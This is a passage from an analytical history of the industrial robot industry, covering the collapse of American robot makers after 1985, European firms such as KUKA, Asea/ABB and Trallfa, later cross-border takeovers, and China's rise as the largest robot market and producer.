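Importing robot arms often made sense for a single company, because it saved development costs and let the company concentrate on software, machine vision and fitting robots into factories, where Americans were strong. But companies that imported arms had less reason to learn how to build better or cheaper ones. GAO describes a disagreement over joint ventures, which used American strengths but left foreign makers to dominate the production of arms. By the early 1990s, only a small number of the about 60 to 70 firms in the American industry made arms.

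### The slump and the exits

In 1985 General Motors expected to have about 10,000 robots installed or on order by the end of the year, and more than 20,000 by 1990. It was buying them for large projects such as its new Poletown plant in Detroit and its Buick City complex in Flint, Michigan. By 1987 the orders had collapsed. Fortune reported poor returns from General Motors' automation programme and wrote that suppliers had often promised performance that the machines never reached on the factory floor.

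Car makers gave a different reason for withdrawing $90 million of orders from GMFanuc. They blamed slow car sales and a shortage of cash, according to the Associated Press's 1991 report *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*. Both reasons could be true. Neither news report gives figures for how well the robots worked, so it is hard to tell whether General Motors would have kept buying with more money. Either way, the American industry had depended on a few large modernisation projects that were unlikely to continue at the same rate.

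GMFanuc's sales fell by about 35 percent in 1987, to $103 million, and it laid off 220 of its 700 employees. Fanuc was profitable enough to wait for the market to recover. Its sales had fallen by 29 percent in the year to March 1987, but it still made a pre-tax profit of 28 percent of sales, even though it had not raised its American prices when the dollar fell. GMFanuc then looked for customers outside the car industry, and their share of its business rose from 10 or 15 percent to 40 percent. It also began selling to Ford, Chrysler and several foreign car makers. In 1990 it had record sales of $223 million, less than half the $500 million that Mittelstadt had set as its target for the year.

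Its American competitors had less to rely on. General Electric left the robot business after losing at least $200 million trying to supply every kind of factory automation. Asea stopped making robots in the United States. Westinghouse bought Unimation in 1982 or 1983 (Miller and Fortune give different years). By 1987 it was closing Unimation's operation in Danbury, Connecticut, and moving what remained to Pittsburgh. It later sold the business to Stäubli, a Swiss machinery maker.

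Cincinnati Milacron lasted longer and was still the largest American robot maker when it agreed to sell its robot business to ABB, the group that Asea had joined. The Associated Press reported that Milacron had announced the sale in February, apparently of 1991. The GAO dates a foreign company's acquisition of the last large-volume American robot maker to 1990, but it was probably referring to the same sale.

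The Commerce Department blamed the exits on low profits. American makers sold too few robots to bring down the cost of each one, and the industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989. Its investment fell from $22 million in 1986 to $6.5 million in 1989. By then, 19 percent of its employees were production workers, compared with 43 percent in Hogge and Cutchin's 1983 figures. The two surveys covered different companies, but the drop is consistent with a shift from making robots to selling and installing them.

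The dollar's fall after 1985 did not save American robot makers. It should have made foreign robots more expensive for Americans, but imports rose from $88.4 million in 1984 to $181.4 million in 1989. As demand then began to recover, new orders in the third quarter rose from 672 robots in 1989 to 1,236 in 1990, but imports filled more than 80 percent of the 1990 orders.

In 1987 Dennis Wisnosky, the head of an American automation firm, predicted that Fanuc could break away from its American partners within five to ten years. General Motors insisted it would stay in the partnership. About five years later it sold its half of GMFanuc to Fanuc, according to *Fanuc Robotics America*, a history of the company by a robot supplier.

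### The 1983 forecast and what happened

In December 1983, Hogge and Cutchin judged from the reasons buyers gave for their purchases that American robot makers had an overall competitive advantage in their home market. American robots scored 567 for service and training, compared with 77 for foreign robots, and 581 for the supply of spare parts, compared with 49. Foreign makers did better only on purchase price and maintenance costs.

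These scores partly reflected past sales. Customers had bought many more American robots than foreign ones, so they had more reasons to give for choosing American robots. Low price made up 28 percent of the total score for foreign robots but only 11 percent for American ones. American makers' largest advantages were also easy to lose. A foreign company could improve its service by opening an American office and stocking more spare parts, or finding an American partner, as Fanuc had already done.

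In the same study, American makers expected to produce a total of 3,395 robots in 1984 and 22,223 in 1988, an increase of 59 percent a year. Many of these would be small educational robots. Without them, the 1988 figure was 8,900. The table compares the projections with the nearest available results.

| Measure | Expected for 1988 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American output, all robots | 22,223 | Probably under 5,000 in 1988 |
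| Value of American output | $807 million | $150.6 million in 1989 |
| American market | About $1 billion | About $290 million in 1989 |
| Import penetration | 18 percent | At least 62.7 percent in 1989 |

The figure for 1988 output is an estimate. The Commerce Department counted 6,534 American-made robots in 1984, 5,466 in 1985 and 6,150 in 1986. At 1986's average price, the $150.6 million shipped in 1989 would have been about 3,700 robots. The number of robots in American factories gives a similar result. It rose by about 24,600 between 1983 and 1988, and the industry association counted 17,565 sales from 1984 to 1986. That leaves about 7,000 for 1987 and 1988 together, including imports, or somewhat more if factories scrapped many old robots. American makers probably produced less than a quarter of what they had projected for 1988, and well below even the 8,900 that excludes educational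 robots.

The $807 million is also doubtful. Hogge and Cutchin assumed a price of $65,000 for an ordinary robot and $3,000 for an educational one, which would make the projected output worth about $620 million. The outcome was far below either figure. By 1989, American shipments had fallen 45 percent from their 1985 peak of $276 million, a larger drop than the 33 percent the Commerce Department measured from 1984.

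The forecast was wrong about demand as well as competition. Imports of $181.4 million, at 62.7 percent of the market, imply that Americans bought about $290 million of robots in 1989, of which American makers supplied about $108 million. If those makers had kept the 82 percent share assumed in the forecast, they would have sold about $237 million. That is more than double their actual domestic sales, but less than a third of what they expected.

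Adding up the makers' own projections probably made the error worse, because several companies could have been counting on the same customers and many were new firms with little sales experience. Even the size of the existing market was uncertain. Earlier in 1983 the Commerce Department had put American robot purchases for 1982 at $203 million, while Hogge and Cutchin's survey found less than $138 million.

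### Warning signs in the 1983 report

Hogge and Cutchin doubted the makers' projections. They noted that in 1970 the industry had predicted $1 billion of shipments by the early 1980s, and that shipments in 1983 would be less than a fifth of that. They also warned that imports could grow faster if American companies bought more foreign robots to compete on price. They judged that American makers had an advantage in 1983, but did not predict that it would last.

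The median producer had a loss equal to 23 percent of its sales revenue in 1979 and 18 percent in 1980. The loss was smaller in 1981 and much larger in the years that followed. (The report's executive summary mistakenly describes the 1979 figure as a positive return, but the table and the text beside it both give a loss.) Over the five years to 1983, the industry's losses equaled about 28 percent of its sales revenue. Many of the makers would therefore need new money to survive a slump, though the losses alone did not prove that they would fail, since new industries often lose money while they develop products and look for customers.

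Makers were also expanding capacity faster than they gained customers. Their capacity grew from 1,264 robots a year in 1979 to 6,827 in 1983, but they never used more than 55 percent of it. The six largest makers cut their investment sharply in 1982, while newcomers kept adding capacity. The established firms, which knew the customers best, may have been less confident than the combined projections suggested. In 1989 the remaining makers were still using only 54 percent of their capacity.

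High prices were a more specific warning, because American makers were most expensive in the kinds of robot expected to sell. The table shows the average prices American buyers paid between 1979 and 1983.

| Type of robot | American-made | Foreign-made |
|---|---|---|
| Spot welding | $88,000 | $90,000 |
| Arc welding | $105,000 | $71,000 |
| Painting and coating | $168,000 | $82,000 |
| Assembly | $106,000 | $43,000 |

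American makers could match foreign prices for spot-welding robots, but their domestic shipments of these robots had fallen from 644 in 1981 to an expected 372 in 1983, as car plants filled up with them. Makers expected future growth to come mainly from assembly, where American robots cost more than twice as much as foreign ones. American assembly robots carried heavier loads, while foreign ones mostly put together electronic products, and some buyers chose foreign robots because they did not want to pay for lifting power they would never use. Hogge and Cutchin also noted that American research focused mostly on more complex machines, while Japanese makers put much of their effort into simpler and cheaper ones.

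The Commerce Department and the Chicago Fed later blamed American companies for designing overly complicated robots. People in the American robot industry replied that manufacturers had been too cautious about buying them. The high prices are consistent with both views, since cautious buyers are even less likely to pay for features they don't need.

The robot industry's dependence on car makers was probably the most useful warning, because decisions by a few car companies could affect every American robot maker. Car makers bought 2,787 robots from American suppliers between 1979 and 1983, nearly half of them in 1981. Hogge and Cutchin expected the car industry to take about a third of American robot output from 1984 to 1986. They also knew that General Motors, the largest car maker, now owned half of GMFanuc, a rival to the other robot suppliers, and reported that some in the industry believed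 GMFanuc might become the leading producer. GMFanuc took first place the following year.

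## Robot makers in Sweden, Germany and Switzerland

Two of the robot businesses that American owners gave up went to European companies, Cincinnati Milacron's to ABB and Unimation's to Stäubli. Europe had been making robots almost as long as Japan. It had a few strong makers, which mostly sold expensive welding and painting robots and exported a good share of them, while Japan had scores of makers producing many kinds of robot, often for their own factories. Between 1979 and 1983 Sweden supplied 13 percent of American robot imports by value and Norway 11 percent, according to Hogge and Cutchin. Japan, with a far larger industry, supplied 56 percent.

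### Electric robots before Japan's

In 1973 KUKA, a maker of welding equipment in Augsburg, Germany, built the Famulus, the first industrial robot with six joints driven by electric motors. The first Unimate had only five axes of movement. KUKA already knew what car makers needed, because it had supplied Volkswagen with a welding line in 1956 and Daimler-Benz with a robotic one in 1971.

The Swedish electrical company Asea followed in 1974 with the IRB 6, an electric robot controlled by a microprocessor. Milacron's T3, introduced the year before, used a minicomputer and still had a hydraulic arm. A microprocessor fits the calculating part of a computer onto one chip, which made the controller smaller and cheaper. The IRB 6 had five joints and could lift six kilograms. Its first buyer was a small engineering firm in southern Sweden, which used it to polish steel pipes.

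Both companies were early users of strain-wave gears, which largely avoid the play between gear teeth that had made Unimation prefer hydraulics.

Yaskawa and Fanuc built their electric robots in 1976, two or three years after Asea and KUKA, and Unimation shipped the PUMA in 1978. The two European companies therefore did not have to switch from hydraulics when car makers began asking for electric robots in the early 1980s, which probably helped them survive a change that hurt Unimation.

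European firms started early but did not become the largest producers. West German firms made about 1,600 robots in 1982, half as many as Japanese firms had made in 1980. The German robots were worth 260 million marks ($108 million), or about $67,500 each. Their total value was three-quarters that of American shipments that year. Asea also sold few robots for a company of its standing, which Hogge and Cutchin attribute to its sophisticated and expensive designs.

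### Trallfa's painting robots

Trallfa made wheelbarrows in the small Norwegian town of Bryne. In the 1960s it could not find enough people to paint them, so it built a robot to do the work and began selling it in 1969. A painter guided the arm through the job once while the robot recorded the whole movement, whereas the early Unimate recorded only the stopping points.

By the early 1980s, 80 percent of the world's painting robots used Trallfa's technology, but Trallfa did not build all of them. It had sold the production and marketing rights for North America to an American company and those for Japan to a Japanese one, and kept the rights for Europe. Its own output in 1982 was worth only about $12 million, which would be about 150 robots at $82,000 each, the average price American buyers paid for a foreign painting robot.

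Licensing worked better for Trallfa than for Unimation, at least up to 1983, perhaps because the market for painting robots was small and gave a licensee little reason to develop a rival design. Car makers wanted thousands of welding robots, so a company like Kawasaki could gain much more by designing its own.

### Customers, workers and research money

West Germany had hardly any robots when its manufacturers began to take an interest in them in the early 1970s. Hogge and Cutchin credit individual firms, government money and research institutes with closing most of the gap. The table gives the German trade association's count of the robots in use.

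| Job | 1977 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding | 86 | 477 | 998 | 1,728 |
| Painting and coating | 90 | 155 | 231 | 397 |
| Assembly | 2 | 50 | 101 | 122 |
| Loading and unloading | 0 | 0 | 374 | 194 |
| Other work | 107 | 141 | 597 | 1,060 |
| All robots | 285 | 823 | 2,301 | 3,500 |

The number of loading robots jumps from zero to 374 and then falls by almost half, so the association may have changed how it sorted or counted machines in 1981. The growth in welding is steadier and easier to believe. By 1982 welding robots were half of the total and assembly robots less than 4 percent. In Japan, the electronics industry was using large numbers of robots for assembly.

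Car makers played a large part in West Germany's robot industry. The largest of the country's roughly 50 robot producers was Volkswagen, its largest car maker, which built robots for its own plants and licensed the technology to General Electric. Makers of car parts, machine tools and aircraft also built robots. Japan was similar, in that many firms there started by making robots for themselves. But five firms had 70 percent of German production, while the ten largest Japanese makers had only 42 percent of their country's sales. Germany was closer to the United States, where six firms had about 80 percent, so concentration alone does not explain why the American makers failed.

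Having car plants nearby was neither necessary nor sufficient for domestic robot makers to succeed. Norway had no large car makers, and Trallfa sold almost everything abroad. Britain had several, but subsidiaries of American companies mattered more to British robot production than domestic firms did. Nearby customers probably help most when the robot maker already works with them, as KUKA did by selling complete welding lines.

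Labour shortages explain Trallfa's first robot well, though later Norwegian users also wanted to spare people from painting, welding and heavy lifting. The Commerce Department's 1991 assessment counted Sweden and West Germany among the countries short of workers, but that description fits the early years better than the 1980s. By 1983 West Germany had an unemployment problem, and the trade association was running publicity to persuade people to accept robots. Even so, the number of robots in use had roughly quadrupled in two years. Companies that had learned to use robots evidently had other reasons to buy them.

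The 46 research projects that the West German government had supported since 1974 cost 76.3 million marks. Spread evenly over nine years, this comes to a yearly amount equal to about 3 percent of the value of German robot output in 1982. The money would have mattered more in the mid-1970s, when the industry was tiny, but it came too late to explain the Famulus. The research institutes may have mattered more than the sum suggests, because the trade association helped pass their results to producers and users. In Norway, too, robot makers worked closely with four research institutes.

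A few German firms licensed foreign technology, and one of them later dropped its licence to develop its own robots. Most of the technology was developed in Germany, and by the 1980s German researchers had moved from catching up to improving the sensors and controls that assembly robots needed. The leading producers from the United States, Sweden and Norway also had strong positions in Germany, so German firms had to compete at home while they were still learning.

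By Tani's counts, Sweden had the most robots per worker until Japan passed it in 1981, and in 1984 Sweden still had four times as many per manufacturing employee as West Germany. Asea and a smaller firm with close ties to it made about 72 percent of Sweden's robots, according to Hogge and Cutchin.

### From Asea to ABB

In 1988 Asea merged with Brown Boveri, a Swiss electrical company, to form ABB, headquartered in Zurich. This made Switzerland home to one of the world's leading robot makers, although the robots came from Sweden. The group also acquired Trallfa's robot business and, in the early 1990s, Milacron's.

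ABB sold more robots than Milacron, so it could make money from a business that Milacron was losing faith in. As an invented example, suppose a new range of robots costs $20 million to develop and stays on sale for five years. A company that sells 500 a year has to recover $8,000 from each robot, while one that sells 3,000 a year has to recover only about $1,300. On a $60,000 robot, the difference is more than a tenth of the price. The Commerce Department also blamed low sales for the American losses. A large maker that buys a smaller one can stop developing the smaller one's robots, offer its customers the larger maker's designs, and keep its service contracts.

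Stäubli made textile machinery and was new to robots when it bought what remained of Unimation from Westinghouse, so scale does not explain its survival in robotics. The purchase gave it a small electric arm with established users, and Westinghouse had already paid to close the Danbury plant. Small arms also suited buyers outside the car industry, so Stäubli did not have to compete with Fanuc and ABB for orders for robots to weld car bodies. It now builds its robots mainly in France.

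General Electric and Westinghouse were large electrical companies like Asea, but both failed at robots, so belonging to a large industrial group cannot by itself explain Asea's success. The clearest difference is that Asea had designed its own electric robot and had been improving it for almost a decade when the other two entered the market with licensed or purchased designs.

### KUKA's sale to Midea

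In June 2016 Midea, a Chinese household appliance maker, offered about €4.5 billion for KUKA. The bid caused a political row in Germany, where Angela Merkel, then chancellor, had recently shown KUKA's robots to Barack Obama at the Hanover trade fair. Critics were especially unhappy that no European investor made a counter-offer, according to idowa's *Wie sich Kuka seit der Übernahme aus China verändert hat* (2026). Midea promised to protect KUKA's sites and jobs until the end of 2023. It completed the takeover in January 2017 with 94.55 percent of the shares, after the United States had also approved it, and bought out the remaining shareholders in 2022.

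KUKA still has its headquarters in Augsburg and had about 14,500 employees worldwide in 2025. The anger over the sale has died down, and idowa reports that the weak economy and the crisis in the car industry now trouble the company more than its Chinese owner does. *Warum bleiben Kuka von 3,9 Mrd. Euro nur 58,7 Millionen?* (Dobler, 2026) puts KUKA's 2025 margin at only 1.5 percent of revenue. ABB's robot division had a margin of 12.1 percent in 2024, but the two figures may measure profit differently, and KUKA also builds production lines and warehouse systems.

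The low margin makes it hard to judge Midea as an owner. If KUKA cut more jobs in Augsburg, the cause could be the shortage of orders from car makers rather than a decision to move work to China. KUKA had already cut 250 jobs in its production-line business in late 2017, which its managers blamed on troubled projects. Midea's promise also covered most of the period since the takeover, so there have been less than three years to see how it acts without that constraint.

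### SoftBank's agreement with ABB

ABB had planned to list its robot division as a separate company, but on 8 October 2025 it agreed to sell the division to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, at a value of $5.375 billion. The division had about 7,000 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024. The price was 2.3 times that revenue and about 19 times operating profit. In its announcement, ABB said the robots had few links with the rest of its business in electrification and automation. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, wanted to combine the robots with artificial intelligence.

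ABB expected to complete the sale in mid-to-late 2026, but the companies needed approval in China, where the division develops and makes robots and has its largest national market. China's competition authority approved the deal, but *5,4 Mrd. $ für ABB-Roboter* (Ciupek, 2026) explains that a second review then went against it. On 4 November 2026, SoftBank learned that the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had barred it from buying the Chinese part of the business, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026).

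The objection reportedly concerned something the robots produce besides goods, probably factory data, since Ciupek connects the problem with the digital planning and production systems that ABB develops in China.

The scope of the ban was unclear. According to EconoTimes' *China Bars SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials meant to stop the entire sale. ABB confirmed only the ban on the Chinese business and said that talks were continuing. By 10 November, ABB and SoftBank were considering leaving the Chinese operations out of the sale, according to EconoTimes' *ABB and SoftBank Weigh China Carve-Out After Robotics Deal Ban* (2026). SoftBank would then get the business without its largest market, and the companies would presumably have to agree on a new price and on who could use the shared designs.

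### Who owns a national lead

Several of the best-known Western robot businesses now have owners outside the country where they began.

| Business | Began in | Owner in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unimation | United States | Stäubli (Switzerland) |
| Cincinnati Milacron's robots | United States | ABB (Switzerland) |
| Trallfa's robots | Norway | ABB (Switzerland) |
| Asea's robots | Sweden | ABB (Switzerland), with a sale to SoftBank (Japan) agreed but not completed |
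| KUKA | Germany | Midea (China) |

Production statistics usually count a robot in the country where it is made, so a KUKA robot built in Augsburg counted as German before Midea's takeover and still does. Counted by the home country of the company that owns the manufacturer, the same robot has been Chinese since January 2017, although the factory and its engineers had not moved.

The nationality of a plant's owner has not reliably predicted what happens to its workers. Westinghouse, an American company, closed Unimation's operation in Connecticut, while KUKA is still in Augsburg after almost ten years under its Chinese owner, Midea. But the owner receives the profits and decides where to put the next factory or laboratory. Midea could gradually move KUKA's development to China, and the change would appear in production figures only years later.

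Governments can also have power over foreign-owned robot businesses. ABB is Swiss and SoftBank is Japanese, but China could interfere with their agreement because much of the division's work and many of its customers were there. Germany had a similar opportunity in 2016, because KUKA's headquarters and many of its engineers were there, but it let the sale go ahead. How much control a country gets from having the factories therefore depends on whether its government is willing to use it.

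If ABB keeps its Chinese operations, the business that grew out of Asea's 1974 robot will have two owners. In a count by company nationality, the same model could then be Swiss if made in Shanghai and Japanese if made in Sweden.

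## China's challenge to Japanese and European makers

China could delay the sale of ABB's robot division because it is by far the largest market for industrial robots. In 2025 Chinese factories installed 354,000 of them, or 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of these, or 55 percent.

According to Kodaira, Chinese suppliers had only about a quarter of their home market in the early 2010s. The federation puts their share at 30 percent in 2020 (*China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*), 47 percent in 2023, and 57 percent in 2024 (*China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025). The share slipped in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27 percent while Chinese suppliers' sales grew by 15 percent.

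The table combines the federation's 2024 figures with the 2025 figures reported in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026). The 2025 figures for food and textiles are calculated from percentage changes.

| Industry in China | Robots installed, 2024 | Robots installed, 2025 | Chinese suppliers' share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 83,000 | 96,400 | 59% |
| Cars | 57,200 | 78,900 | 31% |
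| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 78,700 | 90% |
| Food and drink | 8,900 | about 5,600 | 80% |
| Textiles, leather and clothing | 5,700 | about 500 | 100% |
| All industries | 295,000 | 354,000 | 57% |

Foreign makers are strongest in car plants, so the jump in car makers' orders looks like the obvious reason for their gain. But metal and machinery firms, which buy mostly Chinese robots, increased their orders even faster. If Chinese suppliers had kept their 2024 share of each industry, they would still have had almost 57 percent of the whole market in 2025. They must therefore have lost some ground to foreign makers within industries. (The federation has since lowered the 90 percent to 85, which does not change the result.)

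One year's dip does not mean the Chinese advance has ended. Some of these figures vary widely from year to year. Sales in textiles, for example, collapsed a year after growing by 29 percent.

### Why estimates of market share conflict

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (June 2026) called China "a secondary player" and credited Japanese and European firms with about 85 percent of the market for traditional industrial robots. Yet Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, equal to 32 percent of the 603,000 installed worldwide. The 85 percent and 32 percent shares can both be right because they measure different things.

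The 85 percent is a share of revenue, according to *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics* by Michael, who co-wrote the report. The figure assigns each company to the country of its headquarters. The federation counts robots instead, so a small arm that moves phone parts counts as much as a large one that welds car bodies.

| Source | What it counts | How it assigns robots to countries | Result |
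|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | Robots installed in China in 2025 | By supplier | Chinese suppliers 55% |
| Foundation for American Innovation | World revenue from traditional robots | By company headquarters | Japan and Europe about 85% |
| Kodaira | Robots supplied worldwide | By country of manufacture | Japan under 50% since 2019 |

If Chinese makers sold 32 percent of the world's robots and earned all of the remaining 15 percent of revenue, their average robot would have brought in about 37 percent as much as everyone else's. The true figure would be lower, since American, South Korean and Taiwanese makers share that 15 percent. However, the foundation counts collaborative robots separately, and Chinese firms sell many of them, so accounting for them would narrow the gap. A large price difference is still plausible, because Chinese makers sell many simple machines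 and foreign makers supply most of the robots in car plants.

Regional market shares also depend on how KUKA is classified. Michael lists KUKA, Fanuc, ABB and Yaskawa as the four largest makers, with about half of the world's robot revenue, but finds that no company headquartered in China has more than 2 percent of the market for traditional robots. Michael must therefore count KUKA as European, although Midea, a Chinese company, owns it.

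China's own production figures are higher than any of these. The country made 556,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Chinascope's *China Emerges as the World's Largest Robot Producer*. Xinhua (2025) reports that the federation counted only 542,000 worldwide that year, so Chinese statisticians must be using a wider definition of a robot, as Japanese ones did in 1980.

### What is left of the Japanese lead

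Japanese factories made 71 percent of the world's robots in 2008 but have made less than half since 2019, according to Kodaira's figures. They have shipped roughly 150,000 to 250,000 a year since then. Chinese firms now sell about as many in China alone, so Japan has almost certainly lost its lead in the number of robots produced or is about to lose it. Japan still leads by value, and Michael estimates that companies based there earn half of the world's robot revenue.

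Kodaira's measure also overstates the decline of Japanese companies, because robots that Japanese firms build in China do not count as Japanese. European makers moved production there too. ABB moved the functions of its main robot factory to Shanghai in 2006, when China was buying fewer than 10,000 robots a year, and later supplied most of its robots worldwide from Chinese plants.

ABB's move also complicates the trade figures, because robots it exports from Shanghai count as Chinese exports. China's industrial robot exports rose by 48.7 percent in 2025 and exceeded its imports for the first time, according to customs data in the Italian Trade Agency's *China Has Become a Net Exporter of Industrial Robots* (2026). They grew by another 42 percent in the first quarter of 2026, to 3.16 billion yuan (about $460 million), according to CGTN's *China's robotics exports off to good start in Q1* (2026).

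Chinese companies still sold few robots abroad in 2024. That year, the International Federation of Robotics quoted a Chinese industry estimate that exports were under 5 percent of the total. If the total means all the robots Chinese firms made, those firms had less than 4 percent of the market outside China.

Some of Chinese robot makers' foreign sales go to customers they already had at home. The Shanghai maker STEP sells more than 1,200 robots a year abroad. Its customers include Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles electronics for other brands, and BYD, a Chinese maker of electric cars and batteries, according to Jiemian News' *Chinese robot makers push overseas as China becomes net exporter*. STEP is now setting up an operation in Vietnam to find customers for itself.

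### Electronics factories and migrant workers

In October 1978, shortly before he began China's economic reforms, Deng Xiaoping visited a Nissan plant near Tokyo and watched Kawasaki-Unimate robots weld car bodies. Kodaira writes that Deng said the visit had taught him what modernisation meant. But Chinese factories relied on cheap labour for another thirty years.

Much of that labour came from the countryside. Migrants could not easily register as city residents, so they had no right to many public services, and large employers had to provide for them. Some electronics plants had 100,000 or more workers and needed the facilities of a small town. By the mid-2000s wages were rising, and factories struggled to recruit enough people or keep them long enough to become skilled. Foxconn and similar companies began buying robots in large numbers after the 2009 recession.

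At first this mostly helped foreign makers. China took 15 percent of Japan's robot shipments in 2010 and 38 percent in 2020. As a result, Japan's robot output doubled between 2010 and 2018. Kodaira thinks China's true share is now about half, because Japanese robots also reach China as part of production lines built in other countries.

Chinese makers started with the easier jobs. In the 2010s Chinese factories usually chose Japanese or European robots for welding and assembly, and Chinese ones for picking things up and putting them down. Most of the early Chinese robots moved along straight rails, which made them simpler to control than jointed arms. By the early 2020s most Chinese robots were jointed arms.

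Low prices alone were not enough to win customers. In the early 2000s South Korean firms offered jointed robots for far less than Japanese ones, but buyers rejected them as unreliable and poor performers. Chinese makers had a much bigger home market than South Korean firms did, so they could sell simple robots there while they improved the robots that were harder to make. Japanese makers had a similar advantage in the 1980s.

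China's ageing population may help keep demand growing. The federation expects the Chinese market to expand by 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029, partly because of labour shortages, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that ageing countries adopt more robots. But the first big orders came from factories that could not recruit or keep migrant workers, so ageing explains future demand better than it explains how the boom began.

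China uses more robots in total than any other country, but it still has plenty of room to add more. It had 193 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2025, ranking 19th in the world. Japan had 452 and the United States 323, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

### National plans and local subsidies

The central government began seriously promoting robots in 2006, when its five-year plan and a separate technology plan called for more advanced, home-grown industrial machinery. *Made in China 2025*, a ten-year manufacturing strategy published in 2015, named robots among ten priority sectors. The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, directs artificial intelligence research towards robots and other physical uses.

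Provinces and cities fund these plans with subsidies. By Michael's figures, a typical city subsidy covers 17.5 percent of a robot's price, and four-fifths of the subsidies cover more than 10 percent. Japan's special tax allowance of the 1980s was worth about 2.5 percent of the price in the earlier example of a $58,000 robot.

In that example, the Chinese subsidy would be worth $10,150. Because installation cost another $101,500, the subsidy would cut the project's total cost by only 6 percent and raise the yearly return from 25 to 27 percent. The subsidy would matter more for a simple robot that costs little to install, which is the kind Chinese makers sold first.

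Some of the larger sums reported cannot be robot subsidies. *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Guangdong province pledged about $130 billion to replace workers with machines. That would be about $64,000 for every robot in service in China at the end of 2024. The pledge probably covers all kinds of factory equipment and may include companies' own investment.

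### Cheaper reducers and motors

Chinese robot makers at first bought most of their servo motors and precision reducers from Japan and Germany. Kodaira argues that copying a machine with the same parts produces a "70 percent product". The missing 30 percent is mostly knowledge of how to get the best from the parts, which Japanese makers had built up over years of work with demanding customers. Chinese engineers are now gaining that experience in the world's largest robot market.

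Chinese companies are also replacing Japanese parts. Almost all robot makers once bought their gear reducers from two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco. Michael reports that the Chinese firm Leaderdrive supplied about 13 percent of the precision reducers used by the Danish robot maker Universal Robots in 2018 and about 31 percent in 2019. Harmonic Drive Systems is running its plants at half capacity, though weak demand could be a cause as well as Chinese competition.

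The Foundation for American Innovation finds that Chinese robot parts are much cheaper, but China does not control most of the important parts. Robot makers can usually still buy those from Japan, Europe or the United States. China's advantage in parts is therefore mainly cost, and refusing to sell to foreign companies would not stop them from making robots.

Two of the leading Chinese makers, Estun and Inovance, began with other factory automation equipment, much as Fanuc and Yaskawa did. In the first half of 2023, Estun ranked second in robot sales in China and Inovance ranked sixth. Six years earlier, the only Chinese firm in the top ten was in tenth place. Over those six years, Estun's shipments grew eightfold and Inovance's fifteenfold.

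### Collaborative and humanoid robots

A collaborative robot is a small arm designed to work safely near people. Six of the ten largest makers are probably Chinese, and the four companies that lead the wider robot market have only 10 to 20 percent of the collaborative market. Collaborative robots are on average 2.6 times less precise than traditional robots, so they suit makers that are still behind in hardware. A camera and good software can partly compensate by correcting the arm as it moves.

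The foundation suggests that Chinese strength here may carry over to future robots that rely more on artificial intelligence. That could happen if software makes precise hardware less important. But a robot that holds a heavy welding gun still needs a stiff, strong arm, no matter how good its software is.

Chinese companies are further ahead in humanoid robots, which have two arms and usually two legs. Chinese companies made nearly 90 percent of the world's humanoid sales in 2025, and American companies made less than 5 percent, according to ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026). In the first half of 2026, China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids, or 97 percent of the world total, according to an industry report described in the Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026).

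For now, China leads in producing humanoids, but there is little known use of them in factories. Shipments do not show how many do useful work there. China exported more than 8,000 "bionic" robots, a category that probably includes humanoids, in the first five months of 2026. Their uses included equipment inspection, research, education and public services, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's robot exports reached nearly CNY20 billion in first five months*. Kodaira, in a survey published in 2025, knew of no humanoid in industrial use and saw no job that required such an expensive shape. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has warned that outsiders cannot check many of the figures that robot companies and analysts publish.

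### Whether the subsidies worked

The federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's national robotics strategy with modernising its industry. In support, CSIS says that China installs more than twelve times as many robots as its wages would predict, while the United States installs about two-thirds as many as its own would.

The comparison suggests that something besides wages drives Chinese demand, but not necessarily subsidies. Recruitment problems and the large amount of electronics assembly in China would have the same effect as subsidies. In Tani's similar calculation for 1984, the United States had less than a twentieth of the robots expected from its wages, which is a reason to be careful with such estimates.

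It is also unclear from the timing whether government policy caused the rise. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose only slightly between the early 2010s and 2020, despite the 2015 strategy, and then almost doubled in four years. The delay may be because support for research and new companies takes years to produce good robots. Subsidies for buyers are a less likely cause, since a factory that can use them for a Fanuc robot has no extra reason to choose a Chinese one.

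Company accounts give more direct evidence that public money mattered to the makers. In 2016 subsidies equaled between 4 and 49 percent of the net profits of China's four largest listed robot makers. Even with continued support, the median Chinese maker has a profit margin of just under 1 percent, compared with over 4 percent for the industry as a whole. The subsidies have probably kept some weak companies in business and helped others charge less. It is much less clear whether they have created companies that could survive without help.

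Economists have studied the question more closely in shipbuilding, where China also challenged Japan. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes how researchers used a model to infer the size of Chinese subsidies from an unexplained fall in Chinese shipyards' costs after 2006, which had no parallel in other countries. They estimated that without the subsidies, China's shipbuilding industry would have been half as large and Japan would have gained most of the lost business. The subsidies also lowered ship prices, but by their estimate the benefit to buyers was small compared with the $4 billion cost.

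That evidence suggests that subsidies can move production from one country to another and still be a poor use of money. The finding may not apply to robots, because a ship buyer can compare bids from around the world, while a factory also needs local engineers to install and repair its robots. None of these sources estimates how many of the 195,000 robots Chinese makers would have sold without support.

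### The pace compared with Japan's

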